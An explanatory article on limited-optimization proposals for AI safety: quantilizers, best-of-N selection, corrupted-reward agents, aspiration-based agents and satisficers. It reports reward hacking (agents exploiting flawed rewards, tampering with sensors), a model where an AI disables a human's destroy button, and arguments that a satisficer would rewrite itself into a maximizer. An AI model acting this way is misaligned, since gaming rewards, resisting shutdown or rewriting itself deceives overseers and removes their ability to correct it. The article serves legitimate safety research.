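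The proof assumes that an action can do hidden harm but not hidden good. The limit is also relative to the average hidden harm of the staff's own plans. If that average is high, ten times as much could be a disaster.

### The best that this guarantee allows

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward. Suppose the charity requires the expected hidden cost to stay within ten times the staff's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. The entire cost might fall on any single action, so the only way to guarantee this limit is to make no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

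The 0.1-quantilizer is the strategy that raises the most money under that cap. It gives the highest-earning plan as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. False invoices get 1%, gala dinners get 99%, and cake sales get 0%.

The cap is stricter than the KL penalty that developers use in RLHF. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low when one action becomes much more likely if the others change little. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the staff's plans. The strategy that raises the most money at that divergence sends false invoices about 42% of the time. It raises 46 on average, compared with the quantilizer's 20.8, but its expected hidden cost is about 420, compared with the quantilizer's 10.

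Guarding against every possible hidden cost is wasteful if the charity knows something about what could go wrong. If it suspects fraud, it can forbid fraud and maximize over the remaining actions. Quantilization suits situations where people trust a source of actions but can't say what makes those actions safe.

### Best-of-N obeys the same cap

A developer can build a quantilizer from a language model by first sampling and scoring many answers to find the threshold that only the top fraction q exceeds. The developer then samples new answers until one scores above that threshold. This second step takes 1/q samples on average, so a 0.001-quantilizer needs about a thousand.

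A more common method is best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining. It can return a given answer only if that answer comes up at least once in N draws. The chance of this is at most N times the chance of getting it in one draw:

probability of returning a ≤ N × p(a)

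This is Taylor's cap with q = 1/N, so the same limit on expected hidden cost applies. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each multiply that expected cost by at most ten.

They don't perform equally well within that limit. If the charity draws ten plans and takes the one that raises the most, it sends false invoices just under 1% of the time, but 35% of the time all ten plans are cake sales. It raises 14.5 on average, compared with the quantilizer's 20.8. The charity could increase its average to about 18.7 by drawing 100 plans and picking at random from the best ten. The cap would still be tenfold, because each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked.

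The cap helps only while N times the share of bad answers is small. In the earlier example, 2% of the starting model's answers were apologies, so the cap for best-of-100 is 200%, which rules out nothing. Best-of-100 returned an apology 87% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do well if developers tune N carefully, but that it gets worse once N passes a critical point.

They also show how much depends on the base. They compare the base with some better policy by taking the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each answer and averaging it over the better policy's answers. For a quantilizer this average is simply 1/q. If C is the average ratio, then in the worst case no method can guarantee a gap to the better policy smaller than:

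¼ × √(C × mean squared error of the reward model)

If the score's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable gap is 0.1 when C is 16 and 0.25 when C is 100. The guarantee of finding good answers with a flawed score gets weaker as those answers become rarer in the base distribution.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that penalizes this average ratio. It falls between a quantilizer, which limits the largest ratio, and a KL penalty, which limits the average logarithm of the ratio. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy rose and levelled off.

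Other recent methods also aim to stop best-of-N from selecting outputs with misleadingly high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of an answer that is unlike the model's typical output, since the reward model may be accurate only on typical answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots. As N grew, the robots more often chose actions whose scores were too high. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and drew one candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. This resembles a quantilizer, but it helped only modestly. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

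### When some rewards are corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied quantilization to agents that move through an environment and collect rewards. In some states, the reward the agent observes is wrong. One example is a cleaning robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

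Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share c of the states is corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of all states has a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes the threshold and is really worth nothing. The agent then still gets an average true reward of at least:

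δ × (1 − c / (1 − δ))

With a higher threshold δ, the agent chooses among better states, but a larger proportion of them are corrupt. If c is the proportion of all states that are corrupt, the best compromise is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold should be about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true reward. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose almost all of the reward.

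Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent took a million steps in each of 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilizer with δ = 0.2 | True reward, quantilizer with δ = 0.8 |
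| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely because it settled on one tile per run, sometimes the corrupt one. With a single goal tile, it should have chosen correctly half the time and averaged about 0.45 at either threshold. At δ = 0.8 it averaged only 0.05, a gap too large to be chance, so it nearly always ended up on the corrupt tile.

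The guarantee depends on good states being common and corrupt ones rare. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose among many winning strategies. If cheating had scored ten times as much as winning and could be done in many ways, accepting a slightly lower score would not have helped.

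### When hidden benefits matter

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens when the proxy leaves out good effects as well as bad ones. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations. People may forget to mention some of what they want, but they should still act on it when they show how to do the task.

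If the hidden reward can never be more than c, a quantilizer guarantees an average performance of at least:

average explicit reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

In the charity example, k is 1 and c is 0, since the proxy leaves out only harm. The formula gives 20.8 − 10, or 10.8, which is what the 0.1-quantilizer achieved. When the hidden reward has only an upper limit, some quantilizer always offers the best guarantee.

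The last term is there because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask hidden harm. Suppose the staff never consider false invoices, and 10% of their plans are gala dinners and 90% cake sales. Each cake sale brings neighbours together, a hidden benefit of 11, and each gala exhausts the volunteers, a hidden harm of 99. On average, the benefit and harm cancel out, so the staff's plans look harmless. But a 0.1-quantilizer always holds a gala, so it always causes the harm of 99 without the cake sales' benefit to offset it.

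| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Can't be very good, but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizer |
| Can't be very bad, but can be arbitrarily good | Imitation or optimization |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation |

If the worst possible hidden loss is L, an optimizer is guaranteed at least the highest explicit reward minus L, while an imitator is guaranteed at least the average explicit reward minus k. Which guarantee is better depends on the numbers. If no plan could do more than 5 of hidden harm, for example, the charity should maximize, since it would be left with at least 95. A quantilizer might also lose L on every plan it picks, because enormous hidden benefits from other plans could keep the average hidden loss within k, and its explicit reward would be lower than the optimizer's.

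With no limits, anything other than imitation could turn out arbitrarily badly. This may be the most realistic case for a powerful AI system with a broad task, since ordinary actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, both good and bad. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor herself identified. Quantilization is better suited to narrower tasks, where the designer can write down nearly everything that makes a result valuable and only the possible harms are hard to list.

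### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey built three test environments in which the agent receives a misleading reward.

| Environment | What the designer wants | What the agent is rewarded for | Demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish quickly | Being far to the right | 901 |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot moving forward without falling | Leaning forward | 3,835 |
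| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points | 380 |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by the misleading reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the misleading reward.

The reinforcement learning agent exploited the flaw in all three environments and did worse than the quantilizers in each. It parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot lean forward until it fell over, and trapped the pinball so that it bounced indefinitely.

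The quantilizers were less successful against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger values of q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but this is fully true only of the comparison with optimization.

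Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it is the only one of the three where the hidden part can't be positive and Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of demonstrations and imitates them imperfectly. The amount of data may explain much of the result. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 examples for Hopper but only about 4 games for Video Pinball, which is too few for a network to learn much. In Hopper, human players who leaned further forward also tended to move better, so the misleading reward was a useful guide as long as the agent stuck to what people did.

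### Ten decisions in a row

The cap applies to a single decision. If the charity uses a 0.1-quantilizer every week for ten weeks, each week's choice can become ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Suppose one gala does no harm, but galas ten weeks in a row would ruin the charity. Staff choosing for themselves would hold ten in a row about once in 11 billion ten-week periods. The weekly quantilizer would do so 90% of the time, even though each of its decisions stays within the cap.

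One remedy is to treat the ten weeks as one decision. The system draws complete ten-week plans of the kind the staff might make and picks one at random from the top tenth. The tenfold cap then covers the whole period, but the plans raise only about 79, compared with 208 from weekly quantilizing and 39 from the staff. The longer the period, the closer a single quantilized choice comes to what the staff would have done.

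Another remedy is to assume that harm adds up from week to week. Then each week's expected harm is at most ten times the staff's, so the total is too. Taylor gives an example where this assumption fails. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes each equally likely. A computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then runs the record as software. A quantilizer can at most double the probability of each trade, but over a million minutes the record could form a dangerous program that random trading would almost certainly not produce.

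Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for sequences of decisions that assumes less. The hidden penalty may depend on the state the system is in, and the cap applies to how much time the system spends in each state. If the base policy spends 2% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 10%, the ratio is 5. The system then looks for the policy that does best on:

average reward − η × (largest such ratio over all states)

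Here η sets the weight of the hidden penalty. The more time a policy spends in a state the base policy rarely visits, the larger the penalty, regardless of how the individual decisions add up. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that linear programming can find the best such policy exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Kosoy's method requires a finite environment with known rules, and the states must include whatever causes the harm. For the charity, each state could record how many galas it has held in a row, which takes only a few states. For the trading program, each state would have to include the whole history of trades, and a million minutes of trading has 2^1,000,000 possible histories. The method makes the sequential problem manageable when the dangerous combinations are simple enough to describe, but Taylor's example shows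 that they may not be.

### Where the base distribution comes from

MIRI stresses that a quantilizer works only if its base distribution weights actions sensibly. Even a weighting that looks harmless can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent with one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupt one. The agent nearly always ends up in the corrupt state if the base distribution treats all actions as equally likely, but only half the time if it treats the two states as equally likely.

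In practice the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people, and the guarantee would then limit hidden cost to a multiple of the model's rather than the people's. Suppose the charity's staff would never send false invoices, but a model trained on their past plans gives this a probability of 0.1%. Ten times the staff's hidden cost is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer built on the model sends false invoices 1% of the time.

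Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is hard to remove by training. They study KL penalties and call quantilization a closely related approach. In a new situation, an ideal imitator must assign some probability to many actions that the human it imitates would never take, because it has not yet seen evidence against them. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviours, such as pursuing reward above all else. A reinforcement learning agent can amplify that small probability with little increase in KL divergence. More data barely helps, since simple new situations keep arising, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

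The theorem concerns idealized systems. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning. They found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency to assign some probability to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

A single quantilizer offers some protection here that a loose KL penalty does not. Suppose the imitator gives a dangerous policy a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly one in 10¹⁵. Choosing a policy once with a 0.001-quantilizer can raise that to about one in 10¹², which is still negligible. But fifty successive choices with q = 0.5 can multiply the probability by as much as 2⁵⁰, enough to make the dangerous policy certain.

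Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what that person would do. In theory this solves the problem, but computing such an imitator exactly is infeasible, and they had no way to test an approximation.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer is nothing new, because it performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits for describing its strategy. That limit is about 3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = 10⁻⁶.

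The objection is that quantilizing is no safer than restricting what an AI system can output, an approach that safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best strategy that n bits can describe has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ picks something at least as good. Conversely, in a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, a draw from the top 2⁻ⁿ should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and an optimizer needs only about n bits to name its position. Both parts of the argument hold up to a fixed number of extra bits.

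Bits are a good measure of how strongly a quantilizer selects. Best-of-10 also chooses one of ten plans, which takes 3.3 bits. But the comparison is about how high the two systems score, while a quantilizer is meant to limit harm that the score leaves out. The comparison also assumes a base distribution of arbitrary strategies, weighted towards those with short descriptions. A dangerous strategy with a short description would be fairly common in such a base, so Taylor's cap would guarantee little. With a base of human plans, the same 3.3 bits of selection apply to things that people might do. The objection is a good reason to avoid an extremely small q or a base that nobody has reason to trust.

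### What it costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses satisficers and quantilizers as forms of limited optimization. DeepMind accepts the idea behind them, that finding a way to exploit a reward usually takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. But it expects these designs to perform significantly worse because they restrict a system's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. It therefore doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the lost performance.

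This is a judgment rather than a measured result, and the same document notes that most methods of limiting optimization had not been tried in frontier systems. The exception it names is training that optimizes only a short way ahead and relies on an overseer's approval of each step. There is also no settled way to train a quantilizer, which a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls an open problem. Sampling from the base distribution until an action ranks in the top fraction q works for moderate values of q, but a q of one in a million would take about a million draws per decision.

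How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends mainly on the base. If the base is what people would do, a 0.1-quantilizer performs like people in the best tenth of their attempts. The charity gets its gala dinner, but almost never a plan its staff would think of once in a million tries, and such plans are a large part of why anyone would want a more capable system. A developer can avoid most of this loss by using a strong, fully trained language model as the base. Best-of-N already uses such a base, and Huang and colleagues report that developers use methods like it throughout the later training of frontier models. But limiting hidden harm to ten times that model's level is reassuring only if the model is already safe, and its training may have included a lot of maximizing.

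## Can an agent be built to hit a target instead of a maximum?

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a proxy reward and favours those with higher scores, whereas an aspiration-based agent aims to bring expected results into a target range. Much of the work on such agents comes from SatisfIA, a project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project gives the example of a powerful AI system that manages the climate. The system would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world GDP, rather than maximize a complicated function of temperature and economic output.

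SatisfIA distinguishes aspiration-based agents from satisficers, which it describes as treating more as better but stopping early. An aspiration-based agent may aim for something that can be too high as well as too low, such as a room temperature. The upper limit matters because an agent that only has to reach "at least 20 degrees" could still make the room as hot as possible. Goal programming uses similar ranges, but an aspiration-based agent has to reach them through a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance.

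### From one decision to two

Suppose an AI assistant stocks a café's freezer, and the owner wants 6 loaves for the weekend. One supplier brings 4 loaves on average and another brings 10. The assistant can meet the target on average by choosing the larger supplier one time in three:

2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6

For any target between two averages, the right probability is:

probability of the higher option = (target − lower average) / (higher average − lower average)

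A task with two steps is harder because the agent has to react to what happens between them. Suppose the café's only bakery delivers either 8 loaves or none on Friday, with equal probability. On Saturday the assistant can buy more at a supermarket, up to the 12 loaves that fit in the freezer.

| | Bakery brings 8 | Bakery brings none | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest possible total | 8 | 0 | 4 |
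| Highest possible total | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Loaves to buy on Saturday | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Final total | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Before Friday, the assistant can achieve any average total between 4 and 12, and the target of 6 lies a quarter of the way up that range. After the delivery, it aims for a quarter of the way up the range of purchases that are still possible. With 8 loaves in the freezer it can buy between 0 and 4, so it buys 1. With an empty freezer it can buy between 0 and 12, so it buys 3.

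Keeping the relative position never produces an impossible target, and it preserves the average. The lowest totals average 4 and the highest average 12, so totals a quarter of the way between them average 6. Subtracting the loaves that have arrived from the target wouldn't work, because after a delivery of 8, the assistant would need to buy −2 loaves. It could only buy none, and it would buy 6 after a failed delivery, so its total would average 7 instead of 6.

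If the assistant can choose among several actions on Friday, it sets a target for each. An action's target is the overall target if the action can still achieve that average, and otherwise the nearest average it can achieve. The assistant then randomizes between one action whose target is at or below the overall target and another whose target is at or above it, as it did with the two suppliers.

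### Several measures at once

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the idea to tasks with several measures. In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 per piece. The measures are apples, oranges and cost, and the acceptable totals are those with:

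cost ≤ apples + oranges = 10, with neither kind of fruit below 0

This set of acceptable totals covers any trade-offs between measures, so the agent never combines the measures into a single score. The set has to be convex, meaning any blend of two acceptable totals is also acceptable, so a user can't ask for either ten apples or ten oranges while ruling out a mixture.

The agent also needs to know which totals it can achieve. An exact description could be very complicated, so Dima and colleagues approximate it with a few reference policies. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. With one measure, two reference policies mark the ends of a range. With two measures, three policies mark the corners of a triangle, and the fruit example needs four. The agent can achieve any average inside the resulting shape by mixing the policies. The algorithm then works as follows:

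1. Find reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target set.
2. For each available action, work out the expected totals if the agent takes that action and then follows each reference policy. These mark out what the agent can still achieve after the action.
3. Pick one candidate action freely, and one more in the direction of each corner.
4. Give each candidate its own target set by shifting the current one until it fits within what the candidate can achieve, and shrinking it if necessary.
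5. Choose probabilities for the candidates so that the blend of their target sets lies inside the current one. Give the freely picked action as much probability as possible.
6. Draw an action and carry it out. Shift and shrink its target set to fit the new situation, then return to step 2.

An example with one measure shows how steps 4 and 5 work. Suppose the café owner accepts any average between 5 and 7 loaves. The assistant can only achieve averages of 8 to 9 by ordering from a wholesaler, or 2 to 4 by using a corner shop. It therefore shifts the target range up and shrinks it to 8–9 for the wholesaler, and shifts it down to 2–4 for the corner shop. If the wholesaler is the freely picked action, the assistant can give it a probability of at most 60%, which makes the blended range 5.6 to 7. Any higher probability could push the average above 7.

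Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure brings the expected totals into the target set if the agent's model of the world is correct and the reference policies surround an acceptable point. When there is only one measure and the top of its target range is the highest total the agent can achieve, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But as the range shrinks, its top may fall below that maximum, and the agent then has to avoid maximizing, which a satisficer would still be allowed to do.

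### What the guarantee costs

Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and the next state). After that, the time per decision doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for target sets with simple shapes, with at most the fourth power of the number of measures.

There is no proven limit on how long it takes to find the reference policies. Dima and colleagues tested the search in random worlds with ten steps and about a million possible endings, running 1,000 simulations for each number of measures from one to eight. The average number of policies they had to try was always below 2n + 1, where n is the number of measures, so with eight measures the average was below 17.

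The assumptions are more restrictive than these figures suggest. The agent must know the probability of each result of each action, the world must have a finite number of states, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. A developer can meet the last condition by including the time in each state, so that being in the kitchen at 3 p.m. and at 4 p.m. count as different states, but this multiplies the number of states. Even without the time, a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, far too many to list. The published demonstration is a single run on a 5-by-5 grid with two measures and ten steps, and its final result was within the original target set.

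### Using the spare freedom for caution

Usually only one or very few policies maximize a given measure, but many can meet a target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues propose several such criteria.

| Criterion | What the agent should prefer | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | Actions that keep the total close to its average | Avoid extreme results |
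| Information gain | Actions that improve its knowledge of the world | Correct errors in its model |
| Disordering potential | States from which it could not make the future very unpredictable | Limit the damage from a malfunction or a bid for power |
| Deviation from a default | Actions that people, or other agents, take in similar tasks | Avoid strange solutions |

Disordering potential is the highest entropy that the agent could give to the future course of events. In a deterministic world where every choice leads to a different outcome, it is the logarithm of the number of courses the agent could bring about. A robot that can take four different routes has a disordering potential of ln 4, or about 1.4. If it obtains a password that gives it a thousand possibilities, the figure rises to about 6.9. The measure is easy to calculate from a model of the world and requires no knowledge of human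 values. But it counts possibilities regardless of how harmful they are, so a robot that can choose among a thousand colours of paint scores higher than one that can only choose whether to blow up the building.

The agent should not simply minimize these penalties, because a safety score can be as badly specified as any other objective. Dima and colleagues suggest using the noisy maximizer's rule with penalties in place of rewards. This makes cautious actions more likely, and β controls how much more likely. They also regard randomness as a safeguard, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. As with a quantilizer, that holds only if harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones. If there are many moderately penalized actions, the agent can still be likely to choose one of them.

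The evidence for the criteria consists mostly of such arguments, and a small example shows how misleading they can be. In *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, Heitzig (2024) considers an agent that has a week to bring home 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. Under one criterion, it tries to keep its target near the middle of what each action can achieve. Under another, it tries to keep each day's change small. Both should discourage extreme actions, but neither leads the agent to pick two apples a day. Under the first, it picks six on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. Under the second, it does nothing for four days, picks two on the fifth and has to pick six on each of the last two.

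Heitzig attributes the failure to criteria that look only one step ahead, and proposes measures such as disordering potential because they take later actions into account. Heitzig ends the post by announcing simple environments in which to test them. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the list of posts in the project's series, continues with one post on complexity and another on the damage that misaligned optimization can do, but includes none on test environments.

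SatisfIA also argues that flexible target ranges reduce the risk from Goodhart's law. They do remove the incentive to push a measure to its extreme, but if the measure is flawed, an agent can still meet the target without achieving what the measure is meant to track. For example, if the café's assistant counts loaves with a sensor, it could tamper with the sensor to make it show 6. An added penalty for unusual behaviour might prevent this.

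### When an average hides the extremes

An agent asked for one degree of warming could toss a coin to choose between a plan that warms the planet by 11 degrees and one that cools it by 9, and the average would be exactly right. The fruit buyer could also bring home 20 pieces on half its trips and nothing on the others. This may be tolerable for weekly shopping, because a surplus one week can cover a shortage the next, but only one of the climate plans would be carried out, so the other could not offset its error.

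The project's algorithms reduce the problem by using moderate actions where they can. If an action can still lead to the target, the agent doesn't need to balance it against one that errs in the opposite direction. Dima and colleagues also show how the agent can calculate the variance of its total, so it can favour policies with more predictable results.

Low variance doesn't make up for a badly chosen target average, though. When the bakery delivers, the café has at least 8 loaves, so to keep the average at exactly 6, the assistant must leave it with no more than 4 after a failed delivery, even though the supermarket has plenty. The least variable way to meet the target is to end with 8 loaves after a delivery and 4 after a failed one. The assistant could find this solution with a different pair of reference policies, but the owner would probably still prefer 8 and 6, which averages 7.

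A better answer is to include a limit on the chance of bad outcomes in the target. Dima and colleagues point out that a measure can be 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not, so that its average is the event's probability. The owner could accept any average from 6 to 7 loaves but require at most a 1% chance of ending with fewer than 5. The assistant could then buy 5 loaves after every failed delivery, for an average of 6.5. A user can limit the chance of a disaster in the same way, as long as they think of it in advance and the agent's model predicts it correctly.

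### Learning to hit a target

The planning algorithm needs a complete model of the world. In 2023 Heitzig supervised a two-month internship project that tried to do without one by changing Q-learning. That method learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It updates its estimate for an action using the reward it has just received plus the highest estimate among the actions it can take next. The project replaced the highest estimate with a point between the lowest and the highest:

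new estimate = reward + γ × (lowest + λ × (highest − lowest))

The setting γ discounts later rewards. At λ = 1 the agent maximizes, and at λ = 0 it minimizes.

In multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, as with slot machines, and its choices don't affect what it can do later, the average reward rose linearly with λ, so a developer could hit a target by choosing the right λ. That relationship didn't hold when actions affected later options. In one small example the average reward was 20λ², so an average of 10, half the maximum, required a λ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. A developer would have to know the environment well to find that value.

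The project then gave the agents an explicit target and passed it from step to step, as in the café example. In the bandit problems, average results eventually came close to the target, but early in training the agents underestimated their rewards, aimed too high and overshot. They later compensated by avoiding rewards towards the end of each round. The method was unreliable in more complex environments. Subtracting the rewards received so far from the target often worked better there, although that rule can't guarantee that the average will match the target.

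One reason is that hitting a target requires more accurate estimates than maximizing does. If an agent believes that every order will bring half as many loaves as it really does, it can still tell which order is largest. But if it wants 6 loaves, it will choose an order that brings 12. Training separate estimates for the upper and lower limits helped. After a million steps, passing the target forward worked as well as subtraction in the bandit problem and a simple boat race, but it still did poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit.

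Heitzig switched to planning partly because many of these problems came from the learning method, not from the idea of a target. Dima and colleagues later wrote that preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest learning can work. An earlier reinforcement learning method can also aim for a convex set of averages, but it may need a hundred times as many rounds of learning to cut its error to a tenth. Dima and colleagues expect their approach to need far fewer rounds, if the number of reference policies it has to try stays as low as in their simulations.

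### From targets to human power

Dima and colleagues issued a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025, but Heitzig's research has since changed direction. In his Future of Life Institute profile, Heitzig says he turned to human empowerment and disempowerment "after exploring multi-criterion satisficing". In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) explore AI agents whose explicit task is to empower people and manage the balance of power between people and machines.

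Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the theory further. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could attain, whatever they happen to want. With the parameter value the paper favours, the formula is:

power in bits = log₂(sum over possible goals of (chance of attaining the goal)²)

Goals that take longer to attain count for less. Someone who could attain any one of eight goals immediately and with certainty has 3 bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, they would have 1 bit. The AI system combines everyone's power over time into one number, giving the most weight to the people with the least power.

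The system then tries to increase that number, so this is a return to maximization in a mild form. It chooses by the noisy maximizer's rule, with human power as the reward and 2 in place of e. With β at 1, an action that is one bit better is twice as likely to be chosen, and with β at 10 it is about a thousand times as likely. Heitzig and Potham keep the maximization soft because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a full maximizer might drive those to undesirable levels. They mention using a threshold instead, such as requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy.

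Heitzig and Potham's analysis includes a simple model in which a person can pause or destroy the system. In most cases the system leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the whole approach, and plan to develop methods for estimating human power in worlds too large for exact calculation.

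## Would a satisficing AI stay one, and would it be safe?

An agent that stops at "good enough" can still do harm while reaching that point. It might also stop being a satisficer once it can rewrite itself or build other agents.

### What a threshold leaves open

Suppose an AI system has to keep a room from getting too bright. It could draw the curtains, launch a satellite to block the sunlight or destroy the sun. All three would keep the brightness below the threshold, so the goal gives no reason to choose one over another. Exact ties like this are rare for a maximizer but routine for a satisficer, so a satisficer's behaviour depends on how it breaks them.

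The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to make the least effort it can or leave the rest of the world alone, although people tend to picture it that way. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed this out in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015). A reader's comment on the post gives an extreme case. If making ten paperclips is about as easy as making ten paperclips and killing everyone, a satisficer may do whichever its search finds first.

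Another comment suggests having the system consider options roughly from least to most effort and harmful side effects, so it would reach the curtains long before the satellite. If the order were exact, the system would choose the option with the least effort and harm among those that meet the threshold. But it would then be minimizing a measure of harm, which can be as flawed as any other proxy.

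Armstrong wanted a satisficer that offers little help to a maximizer with the same goal and little resistance to an agent working against that goal. A fixed threshold doesn't limit the resistance. The system is idle while the room is dim enough, but if someone keeps opening the curtains, it may use everything it has to close them. Armstrong therefore let the threshold depend on how hard the goal is to reach, much as Simon's aspiration level falls when good options are scarce.

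Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, sketched a way to build such a system without listing everything it should leave alone:

1. A designer program wants to raise one goal, u, and lower another, v, but doesn't know what either goal is. It can act only by designing a satisficer.
2. A verifier program, which mostly wants to raise v, can veto the design.
3. If the design passes, the satisficer receives u as its goal.

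The designer has no reason to build a satisficer that raises v, and the verifier rejects one that lowers it. Since v could be almost anything, the satisficer has to achieve u while changing little else. Killing everyone would count as a large change because it would remove opposition to a later v-maximizer.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, replied in the comments that this works only if the goals under consideration include something close to human values. If they all concern physical objects, for example, a satisficer might lobotomize everyone without affecting any of those goals. The scheme doesn't require anyone to write down human values exactly, but it does assume that u has an upper limit that is easy to approach.

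### Rewriting itself

Armstrong had made a bolder claim four years earlier, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The satisficer in that post has a utility function U and is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it can modify its own code, it can compare two futures:

expected U if a U-maximizer exists ≥ expected U if a U-satisficer exists

The inequality holds unless others punish an agent for being a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So if the satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its target, it could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the planning to its new self. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself.

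Several readers objected that a satisficer whose current plan already meets its target has no reason to change. Others asked why it couldn't act like a maximizer when necessary, without rewriting itself. A reader answered the second question with an example about a game show. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin, and if Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10.

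Sally knows that if she wins, she will take the 9, because 9 is enough. Her expected prize is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so before the toss, Sally can reach her target in expectation only by becoming a maximizer.

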